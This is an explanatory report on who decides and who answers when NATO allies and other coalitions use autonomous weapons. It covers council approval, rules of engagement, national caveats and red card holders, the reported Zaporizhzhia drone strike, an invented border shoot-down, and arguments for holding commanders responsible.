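# Who answers for autonomous forces in an alliance: council oversight, political review and the limits of commander discretion

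## Who decides and who answers when allies use autonomous forces

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. In a military alliance such as the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), no single person decides to use one. A council of member governments gives political direction, each government chooses which forces to lend, a commander from one country gives orders to crews from others, and companies supply the equipment and its software. When a crew switches the weapon on, it is possible that none of these people knows exactly what it will hit. If it kills someone nobody meant to kill, the allies have to work out whose decision that was, who must explain it and who bears the consequences.

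No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Since 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed them in Geneva. On 21 November 2026 their review conference gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The existing law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. Its main rules require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer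 robots’?* (2026).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares definitions from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the chair of the Geneva expert group. All three are based on the weapon's capacity to select and engage (attack) targets without human intervention. The meaning of "select" is less settled. It is usually understood to mean that people describe a category of target in advance, such as vehicles of a certain type, and the system identifies a specific target within that category by matching its sensor data to the description. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe these weapons as triggered by their environment, which is why the user does not know the specific target, time or place of the attack.

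A remotely piloted drone has no pilot on board, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a distant operator picks the target and fires. Much military AI also leaves the decision to attack to a person and only supports it by finding, ranking or recommending targets. For example, Ukraine's defence ministry worked with a NATO centre on software that predicts drone attacks and helps to plan artillery fire (Outlook India, 2026). Unlike such software, an autonomous weapon applies force, and Sari notes that the legal rules on weapons therefore apply to it.

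The Phalanx, an autonomous radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no input from its operator. Systems like it have caused limited controversy because, as Sari points out, their users have mostly aimed them at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. The newer worry is weapons that search for a wider range of targets where civilians live.

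### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that no human had chosen the final target. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software searched for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks.

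The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six in which this one flew gave off no radio signals, which is good evidence that nobody was steering. This does not show that software picked the target, because a drone can also follow a programmed route to a fixed point, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is stronger evidence of that. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones, one of them unencrypted, and said that its contents showed stored images of the terrain and the types of object that the drone would attack.

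All of this comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it, according to Outlook India. The Times reporters photographed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the paper that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians.

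The drone also seems to have missed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) places the explosion near the station, and Rzeczpospolita reports that the drone hit the wall of a building next door. An inquiry into the deaths would therefore have to separate a possible failure in choosing the target, which is peculiar to autonomous weapons, from a possible failure in flying towards it.

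A sceptic could argue that the drone was not an autonomous weapon, because the operator chose the petrol station and the software chose only where to hit it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, addressed the general point on the last evening of its September 2026 session, without mentioning this drone. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he distinguished a particular group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as one formation of vehicles, from a category within which the system determines which objects to attack. Under this distinction, a system that picks its targets from a category counts as autonomous. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Zaporizhzhia drone meets his description if its software picked among objects of a learned type, but the case is weaker if the operator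 had already chosen the tanks at that one station.

In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh wanted a human to determine each specific target. Ireland's delegate said that long operating times and distances raised problems of accountability even when a human had named the target at the outset, because the operator's assessment becomes more outdated the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels after launch.

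Russia acted alone in the Zaporizhzhia strike, so the strike is not evidence of how allies share blame. It does suggest that weapons of this kind are now being used in combat. Ukraine is trying out similar systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

### Deciding and answering

This section distinguishes four terms that ordinary speech mixes up. To decide is to make the choice. A person or state is responsible if it had a duty to get that choice right, accountable if it owes an explanation to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence, and liable if it faces a legal penalty or debt, such as a prison sentence or compensation. These roles often fall to different parties. A defence minister may have to account to parliament for a strike she did not decide on and for which no court would convict her, while her state pays compensation to the victims' families.

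States agree that accountability cannot pass to machines. They affirmed this in 2019 and repeated it in the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Geneva expert group (GGE on LAWS). Under that draft, the law of armed conflict binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. But the principle does not determine whether a general, a minister or a software engineer should be held accountable.

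The timing of a check matters as much as who carries it out. Before an attack, lawyers can examine a new type of weapon, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states that have joined the protocol, and politicians can approve the rules for its use. After an attack, investigators can ask what happened, and superiors or courts can impose consequences. Only a check before the attack can save the people in the target area, but it can consider only categories of objects because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will find.

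Sari concludes from this that nobody can fully meet the legal duty to verify a target when switching on an autonomous weapon, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack. The ICRC holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. If Sari is right, part of the duty remains unmet after the last human decision, which makes it harder to settle accountability through careful approval in advance.

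Checks after the event have their own weakness, because they depend on records. The 2025 draft would require states to have effective internal means of investigating and reporting possible violations. The experts changed the text before adopting their final report on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch said when presenting the report that it still contained measures on responsibility and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were dropped. The organisation campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. An investigator would need traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system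 did and why.

### The border example

In this invented case, armed drones have been crossing into state C at night, and its allies have joined its defence, so the law of armed conflict applies. State A sends a battery of interceptor missiles with its crew. The allied commander is an officer from state B. The alliance's council has approved rules of engagement (the orders that govern when, where and how a force may attack) that allow the battery to operate autonomously against uncrewed aircraft in a strip along the border. One night the battery detects a small, slow, low-flying object that sends no identification signal. The software matches the object to its profile of an attack drone, and the battery fires. The object is a civilian light aircraft with a broken transponder, and the pilot and a passenger die.

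The council approved a category of target and a zone, and its members learned of this aircraft only after it was shot down. State A's government lent the battery through a transfer of authority, which formally gave the allied commander certain powers over its troops. It could have forbidden autonomous mode through a national caveat, a limit on what its own forces may do under allied command. A's legislature may have voted on the deployment, depending on A's constitution, and can question ministers about it afterwards. State C controlled its own airspace and could have closed the strip to civilian flights.

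The commander from state B chose to use autonomous mode that night and set the hours and the sector. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats such choices as a real form of control, possibly stronger than a last-minute intervention, but warns that commanders rarely know in full how a system will behave. The operator, a soldier from state A, had a screen, a stop button and a few seconds. The article argues that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved, because they tire, tend to trust what the machine shows them, and may be unable to keep up with it. Public debate still tends to treat the operator as the last safeguard.

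The supplier's engineers had made their decisions years earlier, when they chose the software's training data and designed the screen. If the data contained few light aircraft, the fatal error was in place before the council met. The machine matched a radar return to a profile and is not accountable to anyone.

The means of preventing the accident were divided in the same way. Boulanin and colleagues group the controls on autonomous weapons into limits on how the weapon operates, such as its targets, area and hours; measures that control its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and arrangements that let people supervise and intervene. In the border example, the council and the commander set the operating limits, state C controlled the surroundings, and the supplier and state A's crew together determined whether supervision would work. Each of them could have prevented the deaths,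 and each could reasonably say that the others were better placed to do so.

### Four views and three questions

States in Geneva mostly disagree about whether autonomous weapons require new law. Russia and the United States, among others, hold that existing law is enough, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. An alliance must also settle which of its members and officers decide how autonomous forces are used and which answer for the results, and there are four main views on how to do this.

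One view is that the commander should answer, because the officer who orders a weapon into use under stated limits makes the last informed human decision about it. Another is that political bodies should approve the use of autonomous weapons beforehand and review it afterwards, because governments and legislatures should decide what risks to impose on civilians. A third is that commanders need authority in advance, because drones and missiles arrive faster than a council can meet. A fourth is that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible, because nobody controlled or could foresee what the machine did, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

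They disagree partly about values, but also about three questions of fact. The first is whether a council's approval changes what a force strikes or only ratifies what commanders would have done anyway. The second is whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation controls the result or only formally signs off on it. The third is who, in practice, has had to answer when allied operations have gone wrong.

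## How the North Atlantic Council authorises and limits the use of force

NATO's 32 member governments make joint decisions in the North Atlantic Council. Each government has an ambassador there, and ministers or heads of government take the ambassadors' places for the biggest decisions. The council controls an operation by approving documents rather than by commanding troops. These documents chiefly set out a plan, rules of engagement, the kinds of target the force may attack and a limit on harm to civilians. Each government that sends forces then sets its own terms for their use. These documents matter more when the weapon is autonomous, because there may be no later human decision about the individual target.

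### Consensus and the silence procedure

The council adopts a decision only if no member objects, so any government can block one. Because the council takes no votes, no government can claim afterwards that the others outvoted it. To hold fewer meetings, the allies often use a silence procedure. The secretary general circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes a decision unless a government objects in writing before then. An objection "breaks silence" and sends the text back for negotiation.

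The silence procedure is quick, but it leaves little record for anyone who wants to hold a government to account. A government that stays silent is as committed as one that argued for the text, yet its parliament has no speech or vote to examine.

A single ally's objection can block a decision by the North Atlantic Council, although the other allies may find a way round it. In February 2003, Belgium, France and Germany blocked a decision to start planning the defence of Turkey before the invasion of Iraq. The other allies moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and reached agreement there once Belgium and Germany had dropped their objections. NATO abolished that committee in 2010, so allies can no longer use this route.

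According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the council's agreement expresses how determined the allies were when they released it, and commanders should expect that determination to change. Signs of change include smaller contributions, cancelled deployments and new restrictions on what national forces may do. A government with doubts about autonomous weapons can therefore let a plan through the council and restrict its own forces instead of blocking the plan.

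### From the initiating directive to the order to execute

When the council wants military options, it seeks advice from the Military Committee and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). The committee consists of the allies' chiefs of defence or their permanent representatives in Brussels. SACEUR commands NATO's operations from SHAPE, a headquarters in Belgium. The committee advises and endorses, but it cannot authorise an operation.

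Planning starts with an initiating directive, in which the council sets the objectives and limits. SACEUR's staff then write a concept of operations, a fairly short account of how the force would reach those objectives. Once the council approves the concept, the staff write the full operation plan, which covers the mission, chain of command, funding and targeting arrangements. The plan goes through the Military Committee to the council for approval.

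The council starts the operation with an execution directive, which is separate from its approval of the plan, and governments respond by placing forces under SACEUR. For the defence of allied territory, the council has approved strategic plans in peacetime, and SACEUR already has command arrangements with the forces assigned to them. A government may therefore have agreed to a plan years before anyone carries it out, and possibly before the current version of the software in the weapons the plan relies on existed.

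### Rules of engagement

NATO defines its rules of engagement as directives on the circumstances, conditions, degree and manner in which its forces may use force. The council authorises them when it approves the operation plan and keeps the power to change them. A limit on autonomous operation would fit this definition because it concerns the manner of using force.

After that, the rules go through a cycle of request, authorisation and implementation. A commander at any level who finds them unsuitable can request a change and must give reasons. The request goes up the chain of command to SACEUR and then to the council. If the council authorises the change, commanders implement it through orders to their own forces. They may withhold a permission the council has granted, for example by keeping a decision at their own level, but they cannot grant one it has refused.

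The guidance behind this cycle is a Military Committee document, MC 362. The committee issued MC 362/1 in June 2003. The 2019 edition of *AJP-3*, NATO's operations doctrine, still listed that version, but the 2025 edition refers to MC 362/2, so descriptions based on the older text may be out of date. NATO has published neither version of MC 362. The document is a catalogue of numbered rules from which planners choose for each operation, and the chosen rules are normally secret.

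Individual rule numbers occasionally become public. In a reservation to an older edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, one ally wrote that the force in Afghanistan could use military force against terrorists as adversaries only under the conditions of rule 429, parts a and b. The reservation shows how precisely the rules can define a permitted target and how closely an ally may watch the wording, although it did not concern autonomous weapons.

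The council's rules do not restrict the inherent right of soldiers and units to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack. Allies interpret that right differently, and some do not allow deadly force to protect property. An autonomous air defence battery that shoots down a drone heading for its own position may be acting in self-defence, whereas one that protects a town thirty kilometres away would normally need authority under the council's rules, even though the crew may leave the machine in the same mode for both.

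### What the council decides about targets

Rules of engagement govern when a force may attack. The council also decides what it may attack, and *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 doctrine on targeting, describes the process. SACEUR's staff and the commander of the joint task force (the headquarters that runs the operation in the field) draft "target sets", which are broad groups of things that share a function. SACEUR and then the Military Committee endorse the sets before the council approves them. A commander who wants to attack something outside the approved sets must send a request up the same chain.

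The sets are very broad. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) gives examples from the 2008 edition of the doctrine, including ground forces, electric power, transport and industry. Approving a set does not make everything in it a lawful target. The task force's staff must still identify particular objects within the set, check each against the law and the commander's aims, and list those that pass in order of priority.

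Roorda points out that a force has two kinds of target. Some are specific, such as a known vehicle at a known place. Others are defined only as a group, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, because the staff have not yet found or checked the individual vehicles. In ordinary operations, people check each vehicle when it turns up. An autonomous weapon sent after the group has to do part of that checking itself.

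The council also approves the limit on civilian harm for each operation. SACEUR passes this limit to the task force, which can set lower limits for its subordinates. Commanders refer any target that would exceed their limit to someone with more authority. NATO uses the American method for estimating civilian harm because it has none of its own. Analysts take a target's position and its distance from civilian buildings, then vary the weapon and the time of the attack to reduce the expected damage. If the weapon will find its own target, they do not know the exact position or time, so they would have to estimate the harm for the whole area and period in which it may search.

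Some targets are so sensitive that the council wants a say in each one. The initiating directive can require SACEUR to identify these in advance, and SACEUR then approves the attack, rejects it or refers it to the council. This is the closest the council comes to choosing what a force strikes, but it works only if someone has identified the target beforehand. For an autonomous weapon, planners would have to translate the list of sensitive targets into places the weapon must avoid or types of object it must ignore.

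Many attacks never go through this process. NATO distinguishes targeting, where there is time to examine a target, from "combat engagement", where the threat is too immediate. In a combat engagement the council's rules of engagement still apply, but no board reviews the individual target. Air defence against a swarm of drones will usually be combat engagement, so the council influences it mostly through the rules of engagement and very little through the target lists.

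### What governments hand over and what they keep

NATO owns few forces, so SACEUR relies on those that governments lend through a transfer of authority, usually in response to the execution directive. Each government sets conditions on the function, time and place of their use. NATO doctrine distinguishes a transfer, which moves authority from a national chain of command to the allied one, from a delegation, in which a commander passes authority to a subordinate. Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received. If a government lends a missile battery on condition that its crew approve every shot, nobody further down the allied chain can lift that condition.

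The authority comes in standard degrees. The terms are technical, but they determine who may tell a borrowed unit what to do.

| Degree | Who usually holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | The government that sends the force | Everything, including discipline and administration. It never passes to NATO. |
| Operational command | SACEUR, in most cases | Assigning missions and using the force anywhere in SACEUR's assigned area |
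| Operational control | The commander of the operation | Using the force within the plan that the council approved, without breaking up its units unless the sending state agrees |
| Tactical command | A commander lower down | Giving the force tasks within a mission that a higher commander has set |
| Tactical control | A local commander | Directing movements on the spot |

None of these degrees covers a weapon's settings. A commander with operational control can tell a battery to defend a stretch of border, and this seems to include telling the crew how to operate the system, but the sending state can object that its own safety rules for the system take precedence. The terms were written for units of soldiers who carry out orders, and they leave open who controls the parameters of a machine that will choose among targets. Allies would need to settle this in the transfer itself or in the operation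 plan.

Nations keep full command of their forces, so they also keep the power to discipline them. A NATO commander can relieve a foreign operator of a task but cannot put that operator on trial. Under NATO doctrine, commanders may delegate authority but always retain responsibility.

### Caveats and the red card

Allies usually impose national caveats for legal reasons. They have ratified different treaties and have different constitutions, and a soldier remains subject to national law no matter who gives the order. The other reason is policy. A government may have won its parliament's consent to a deployment only by promising to keep the troops out of certain kinds of fighting. Under NATO doctrine, both grounds are acceptable, and governments should tell commanders about their caveats early.

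Commanders and the United States have complained about caveats for decades. Before the Istanbul summit, a senior American defence official argued that caveats made commanders less effective and might put some troops at unnecessary risk, according to a Pentagon news item, *U.S. To Urge NATO Allies to Drop Use-of-Force Restrictions* (2004). In October 2025 the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, told journalists that caveats, especially on fighter jets, made it harder for SACEUR to respond immediately (Euronews, 2025). The caveats in Afghanistan applied to troops and conventional weapons. Allies restricted where their forces could go, which weapons they could use and in what circumstances.

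The complaint that national caveats slow commanders down is fair. A commander with a dozen contingents, each under its own restrictions, has to remember what each may do, even during an attack. But a caveat is also the only limit that a national parliament can insist on without persuading 31 other governments, and it would be the easiest way for a cautious ally to keep its weapons out of autonomous mode. Governments rarely publish their caveats, so outsiders cannot tell whether any ally has already done this.

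A caveat is a standing instruction that someone has to apply to each case. In air campaigns, a national officer whom pilots and planners call the red card holder does this. The practice developed over about two decades of air operations by NATO and by American-led coalitions, in which aircraft crews released the weapons, either on board or remotely. When a central headquarters assigns a target to a Danish jet, for example, the Danish red card holder and a small team of advisers check before the jet may strike whether national rules allow the attack, whether their government would want it and whether the jet has a suitable weapon.

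NATO's targeting doctrine calls the officer who holds a nation's veto the "national approval authority". The officer works at SHAPE or the task force's headquarters, decides on targets within limits set at home, and refers any target beyond those limits to the capital. The veto covers only the officer's own nation, so the commander can still give the same target to an ally willing to attack it. A government can therefore use the veto to stay out of an attack, but this does not necessarily protect the people at the target.

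An officer can use the red card to refuse a target only if there is a target to examine. If state A's autonomous drone is due to search an area for rocket launchers, A's officer can veto the mission, or demand a smaller area or a shorter flight. Once the drone is searching, the officer cannot veto individual targets unless it reports each one and waits for a decision, in which case it is no longer operating autonomously.

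### NATO's policy on autonomy

NATO has developed a separate body of policy on artificial intelligence (AI) alongside the procedures above, and it barely refers to them. It is based on NATO's first AI strategy, which the allies adopted in October 2021 and which contains six principles of responsible use.

Lawfulness means that AI must comply with national and international law. Responsibility and accountability require people to use appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. Explainability and traceability mean that people can adequately understand and review a system. Reliability requires each system to have defined uses and to be tested for them throughout its life. Governability requires that people and machines interact properly and that people can switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Bias mitigation means taking active steps against unintended bias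 in systems and their data.

Traceability would help an inquiry into a bad strike, and so would defined uses for the weapon, because investigators could check whether the commander had employed it outside them. But "clear human responsibility" does not specify which human is responsible, and neither does the Geneva principle on accountability.

In October 2022 the allies added an implementation plan for autonomous systems. NATO's public summary of the plan applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and commits NATO to align with the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that states adopted in Geneva in 2019. The outcomes the allies hoped for included a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, and the ability to deploy them together and manage different levels of autonomy. The first of these suggests that in 2022 the allies had not yet agreed on how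 to describe the systems they were planning to use.

The plan also relies on a Data and AI Review Board, which the allies set up that same month with representatives from each member. Its main task was to turn the principles into a certification standard that developers and armed forces could use, with checks on quality and risk. It also gives allies a place to exchange experience. The board helps to write standards and gives advice, but its published remit contains no power to forbid a weapon, halt its use or investigate a strike. A national government can therefore put a system into service even if the board disapproves.

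The allies revised the AI strategy in July 2024. They kept the six principles, put more weight on testing, and planned an alliance-wide network to evaluate and validate systems. They also took account of generative AI and of adversaries' hostile uses of AI. Better testing could inform council decisions better, since ambassadors cannot judge a weapon's error rate for themselves, but it does not give the council a new decision to take.

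GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes a study that the alliance's Science and Technology Organization released in January 2026. The task group treated human control as a property of a whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions. It found that this control needs attention throughout a system's life and offered 17 possible ways to maintain it. On that view, a single council approval could never be enough. The study is non-binding research, and it leaves the allies to decide who must secure each part of the arrangement.

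### Does the council approve autonomous mode?

None of the public NATO documents discussed here provides for the council to approve an autonomous mode as such. No such step appears in the doctrine's provisions on rules of engagement, the transfer of authority and strategic approval of targets, or in the public summary of the 2022 plan. This does not show that the council never gives such approval. The rules for actual operations are secret, and one of them could allow or forbid a certain weapon to fire without a human decision.

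If the council leaves the matter open, commanders and national governments decide it. Roorda's account of the targeting process supports this reading. In his account, staff consider weapons that can perform targeting tasks without direct human input during the phase when they compare the available means, well after the council has approved its target sets. The joint force commander then assigns the weapon. A NATO command published the volume in which Roorda wrote, but the argument is his own.

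Roorda considers human control sufficient if people do a good job of setting the goals, choosing the kinds of target, limiting the area and time, and deciding whether to launch. The law requires the attack to comply with its rules, but it does not require the machine to apply them itself. Roorda adds that commanders who do not understand a sophisticated system may restrict it more tightly than a simple one. That would be sensible, but it depends on commanders recognising how little they understand.

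NATO's treatment of cyber weapons is a reason to think that autonomy could deserve a separate decision. Its targeting doctrine leaves allies in control of their own offensive cyber capabilities even during NATO operations, may require approval from a higher level than for other weapons, and includes specific warnings about effects that spread through connected systems. The allies evidently thought that ordinary procedures were not enough for weapons whose effects are hard to foresee. Autonomous weapons pose a similar difficulty, but the doctrine's provisions on strategic approval make no comparable exception for them.

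A defender of the present practice could answer that autonomy is a poor category for political approval, because it includes both the Phalanx gun on a frigate and a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town, and the council would waste its time approving the first. The objection has force against a rule covering all autonomous weapons, but less against a narrower one covering, for instance, autonomous attacks on land or in places where civilians live.

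Such a rule would fit in an existing document, the targeting annex to the operation plan. The annex sets out who may approve an attack, what counts as positive identification of a target, which data commanders must archive and how many expected casualties require them to notify their superiors. NATO defines positive identification broadly enough to include friend-or-foe systems and other technical means of recognition. The annex could state whether a software match is sufficient on its own or whether a person must confirm it. That statement would specify how much autonomy the allies have accepted more precisely than a general commitment to human responsibility, and the council could see it before approving the plan.

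### Who signed what in the border example

In the border example, a battery from state A, under a commander from state B, shoots down a civilian light aircraft over state C. The example assumes that the council's rules of engagement expressly allowed autonomous operation. As far as the public record shows, a real council might never address autonomous operation, in which case permission would have come from the commander or from state A.

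| Decision | Who made it | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Operation plan and rules of engagement | All member governments in the council, including A, B and C | Autonomous attacks on uncrewed aircraft within the strip |
| Transfer of authority | State A's government | The loan of the battery, with no caveat on autonomous mode |
| Consent to the use of force on its territory | State C's government | Allied operations in the strip, which stayed open to civilian flights |
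| Order for the night | The commander from state B | Autonomous mode, the hours and the sector |
| Supervision of the battery | The operator from state A | Whether to press the stop button |
| Approval of this particular target | Nobody | |

The last row would also be empty for some ordinary air-defence engagements, because a fast-approaching missile leaves no time to convene a board. In those engagements, however, a crew member usually decides to fire at the object on the screen and can be asked why. Here, the software identified the object and fired within seconds, so State A's red card holder, if it had sent one, had no chance to refuse.

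States A, B and C each sit on the council and had at least one other role, which makes it difficult for any of them to present the shooting as someone else's decision. After agreeing to the rules, State C left the strip open to civilian aircraft and State A lent the battery without a restriction. State B's government has the weakest link to the shooting, since its officer was acting for the alliance and its own forces did not fire.

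Whether the battery broke the rule depends on how the council worded it. If the rule permitted attacks on "uncrewed aircraft", the battery broke it, because the plane had two people in it. The member governments could say that they never authorised such an attack, and an inquiry would look instead at the commander, the crew and the supplier. If the rule permitted attacks on "objects that meet the identification criteria", the battery complied with it. The fault would then lie in the criteria, which SACEUR's staff drafted and the council approved as part of the plan. Governments that want to avoid blame have a reason to prefer the first wording, while commanders who want to know what they may do at night would ask for the second.

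NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially from the phases in which staff develop targets and the commander approves them. These records would help investigators examine what people decided in advance. But to learn why the software misidentified a slow civilian plane as a drone, investigators would need the battery's own data, which belong to state A or possibly to the supplier. The council could have made access to those data a condition in the plan.

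### The European Union and coalitions without a council

The European Union (EU) also runs military operations, and Article 38 of the Treaty on European Union lets a body below the top political level direct them. The Political and Security Committee, made up of national ambassadors, exercises political control and strategic direction of crisis-management operations under the responsibility of the Council of the EU and the Union's foreign-policy chief. The Council can authorise the committee to take the relevant decisions itself for the length of an operation.

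In 2008 the Council gave the committee power to amend the operation plan, chain of command and rules of engagement for Atalanta, the naval operation against piracy off Somalia, and to appoint its commanders. The Council kept the decisions on the operation's objectives and when to end it. Atalanta used crewed ships and aircraft, so it is evidence only of the procedure, not of how the procedure would work for autonomous forces.

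On paper this is a clearer division of labour than NATO's, because a published legal act states which body may change the rules. The EU also lets a dissenting government step aside. Its military decisions need unanimity, but a member can abstain with a formal declaration, which frees it from applying the decision as long as it accepts that the decision commits the Union. NATO's founding treaty has no equivalent, so an ally that dislikes a plan but does not want to block it can only stay silent and send nothing.

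Neither feature settles any question about autonomous weapons. Article 38 does not mention them, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The committee's powers would not cover the border example either, because they apply to crisis-management missions outside the Union. The defence of a member's own territory falls under a mutual-assistance clause, Article 42(7), which does not set up a command or name a body to approve rules of engagement.

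Ad hoc coalitions have no standing council. In the American-led campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, people controlled the strikes and each government decided what its own forces could do. The British parliament approved air strikes in Iraq in September 2014 but did not extend them to Syria until December 2015. Until then, British aircraft could not strike targets in Syria that American aircraft were attacking. An American headquarters assigned the targets, and red card holders accepted or refused them on behalf of their governments.

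This arrangement makes it easier to establish who is responsible for each strike, at least if the governments disclose which of them carried it out, because there is no joint decision for a government to blame. But the members have no shared approval that could set a common limit, and they tend to adopt the lead nation's methods because it runs the headquarters. If the states in the border example had formed a coalition of this sort, the commander from state B could have ordered autonomous mode with state A's consent and state C's permission to operate there. The other members would have had no document in which to agree or object, even though their own aircraft might be flying in the same airspace.

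## The view that the commander should answer

According to this view, autonomous weapons need no new theory of accountability, because armed forces have always sent out people and equipment they could not fully control and have always held a commander to account for the result. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler sums this up as "responsibility follows authority". His example is a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship causes a negligent collision. She loses her command because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

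Filler argues that a commander who authorises a machine to attack certain categories of target within set limits delegates the execution of the attack but remains responsible for it. NATO doctrine has the same rule for delegation to human subordinates. Filler therefore rejects the idea of a responsibility gap, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied to autonomous weapons. Filler thinks any such gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice.

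### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence crews already work under graded permissions called weapons control statuses. The commander picks one of three according to the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and may give different units different statuses. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative American think tank the Claremont Institute, proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons.

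| Status | What the unit may attack | What it would mean in the border example |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | The battery could not fire at the light aircraft on its own unless the aircraft appeared to threaten the battery itself |
| Weapons tight | Only targets that it has positively identified as hostile | The battery could fire if a match with the drone profile counts as positive identification |
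| Weapons free | Any target that it has not positively identified as friendly | The battery could fire, because the aircraft sent no identification signal |

A crew under weapons free does not ask permission for each shot. The commander has already made the main judgement by choosing that status, and on this argument it matters little whether a gunner or a computer picks the target. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, already selects and attacks targets in its automatic mode unless its operator intervenes.

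The article compares two places where a commander might use an autonomous weapon. In the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, warships are large and distinctive and few civilian vessels would be present, so weapons tight or even weapons free could be defensible. In central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, the commander should order weapons hold and have a person authorise each attack. The article recommends that military doctrine reserve the most permissive statuses for places where targets are easy to tell apart.

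A status is an order that a particular officer gave at a particular time, so investigators would not have to work out from the software who had accepted the risk. The proposal is also more cautious than it may sound, since a weapon under hold in a city operates autonomously there only in self-defence.

But a status does not indicate how well the unit identifies objects. A human crew under weapons tight can doubt the label on the screen, for instance because the object flies at the speed of a training aircraft. A machine under the same order applies whatever test its designers gave it, and a software update can change that test while the order stays the same. A commander who sets weapons tight for a machine therefore needs to know how often it wrongly identifies something as hostile.

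### Control before the trigger

Roorda argues more broadly that humans exercise control throughout the targeting process, so the machine does not need to apply the law itself. In his view, the word "autonomous" encourages critics to expect the machine to perform duties that belong to the humans who launch it.

Roorda's account of NATO practice shows how these duties could work. When the joint force commander assigns a task to a unit, the commander may attach stricter or looser restrictions, depending partly on how far he or she trusts the unit to follow the law. A commander could set restrictions for a machine in the same way.

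In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in 2021, turns this idea into a standard. Miller thinks human control is sufficient if it allows commanders to do their existing job. They must understand what the weapon can and cannot do and pass this on to their forces. They must also be able to limit at least when and where it operates, and to investigate when it does something unexpected.

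His main example is an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander could confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Nearer a town, the commander might also need to mark hospitals and religious buildings as areas where the weapon may not fire. If it still could not tell tanks from cars in the streets, a person would have to supervise it, and the commander would have to decide beforehand whether it should stop attacking if the enemy jammed the radio link. An inquiry could ask the commander to justify each of these choices.

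Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object that control at the planning stage, which they call the Dutch approach, is too permissive. They say it helps little with targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified when the mission begins. They find it especially troubling where civilians are present, because after launch no human restrains the weapon.

Roorda's own description of NATO practice gives them some support, because a weapon that searches for a category of target attacks without the approval that an unplanned target normally requires. Planning can make up for this at sea or on an empty road, where the weapon has little to confuse with its target, but it is a much less convincing substitute in a town. Miller largely accepts this, since he requires the commander to add controls as the number of civilians rises.

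### Australia's Accountable Officer

In Australia, an American ally outside NATO, the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official to be accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of each function that uses AI. This official, called the Accountable Officer, must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, and ensure that it has a suitable form of human control and that its users are trained. Accountable Officers may delegate authority, but this does not reduce their own accountability.

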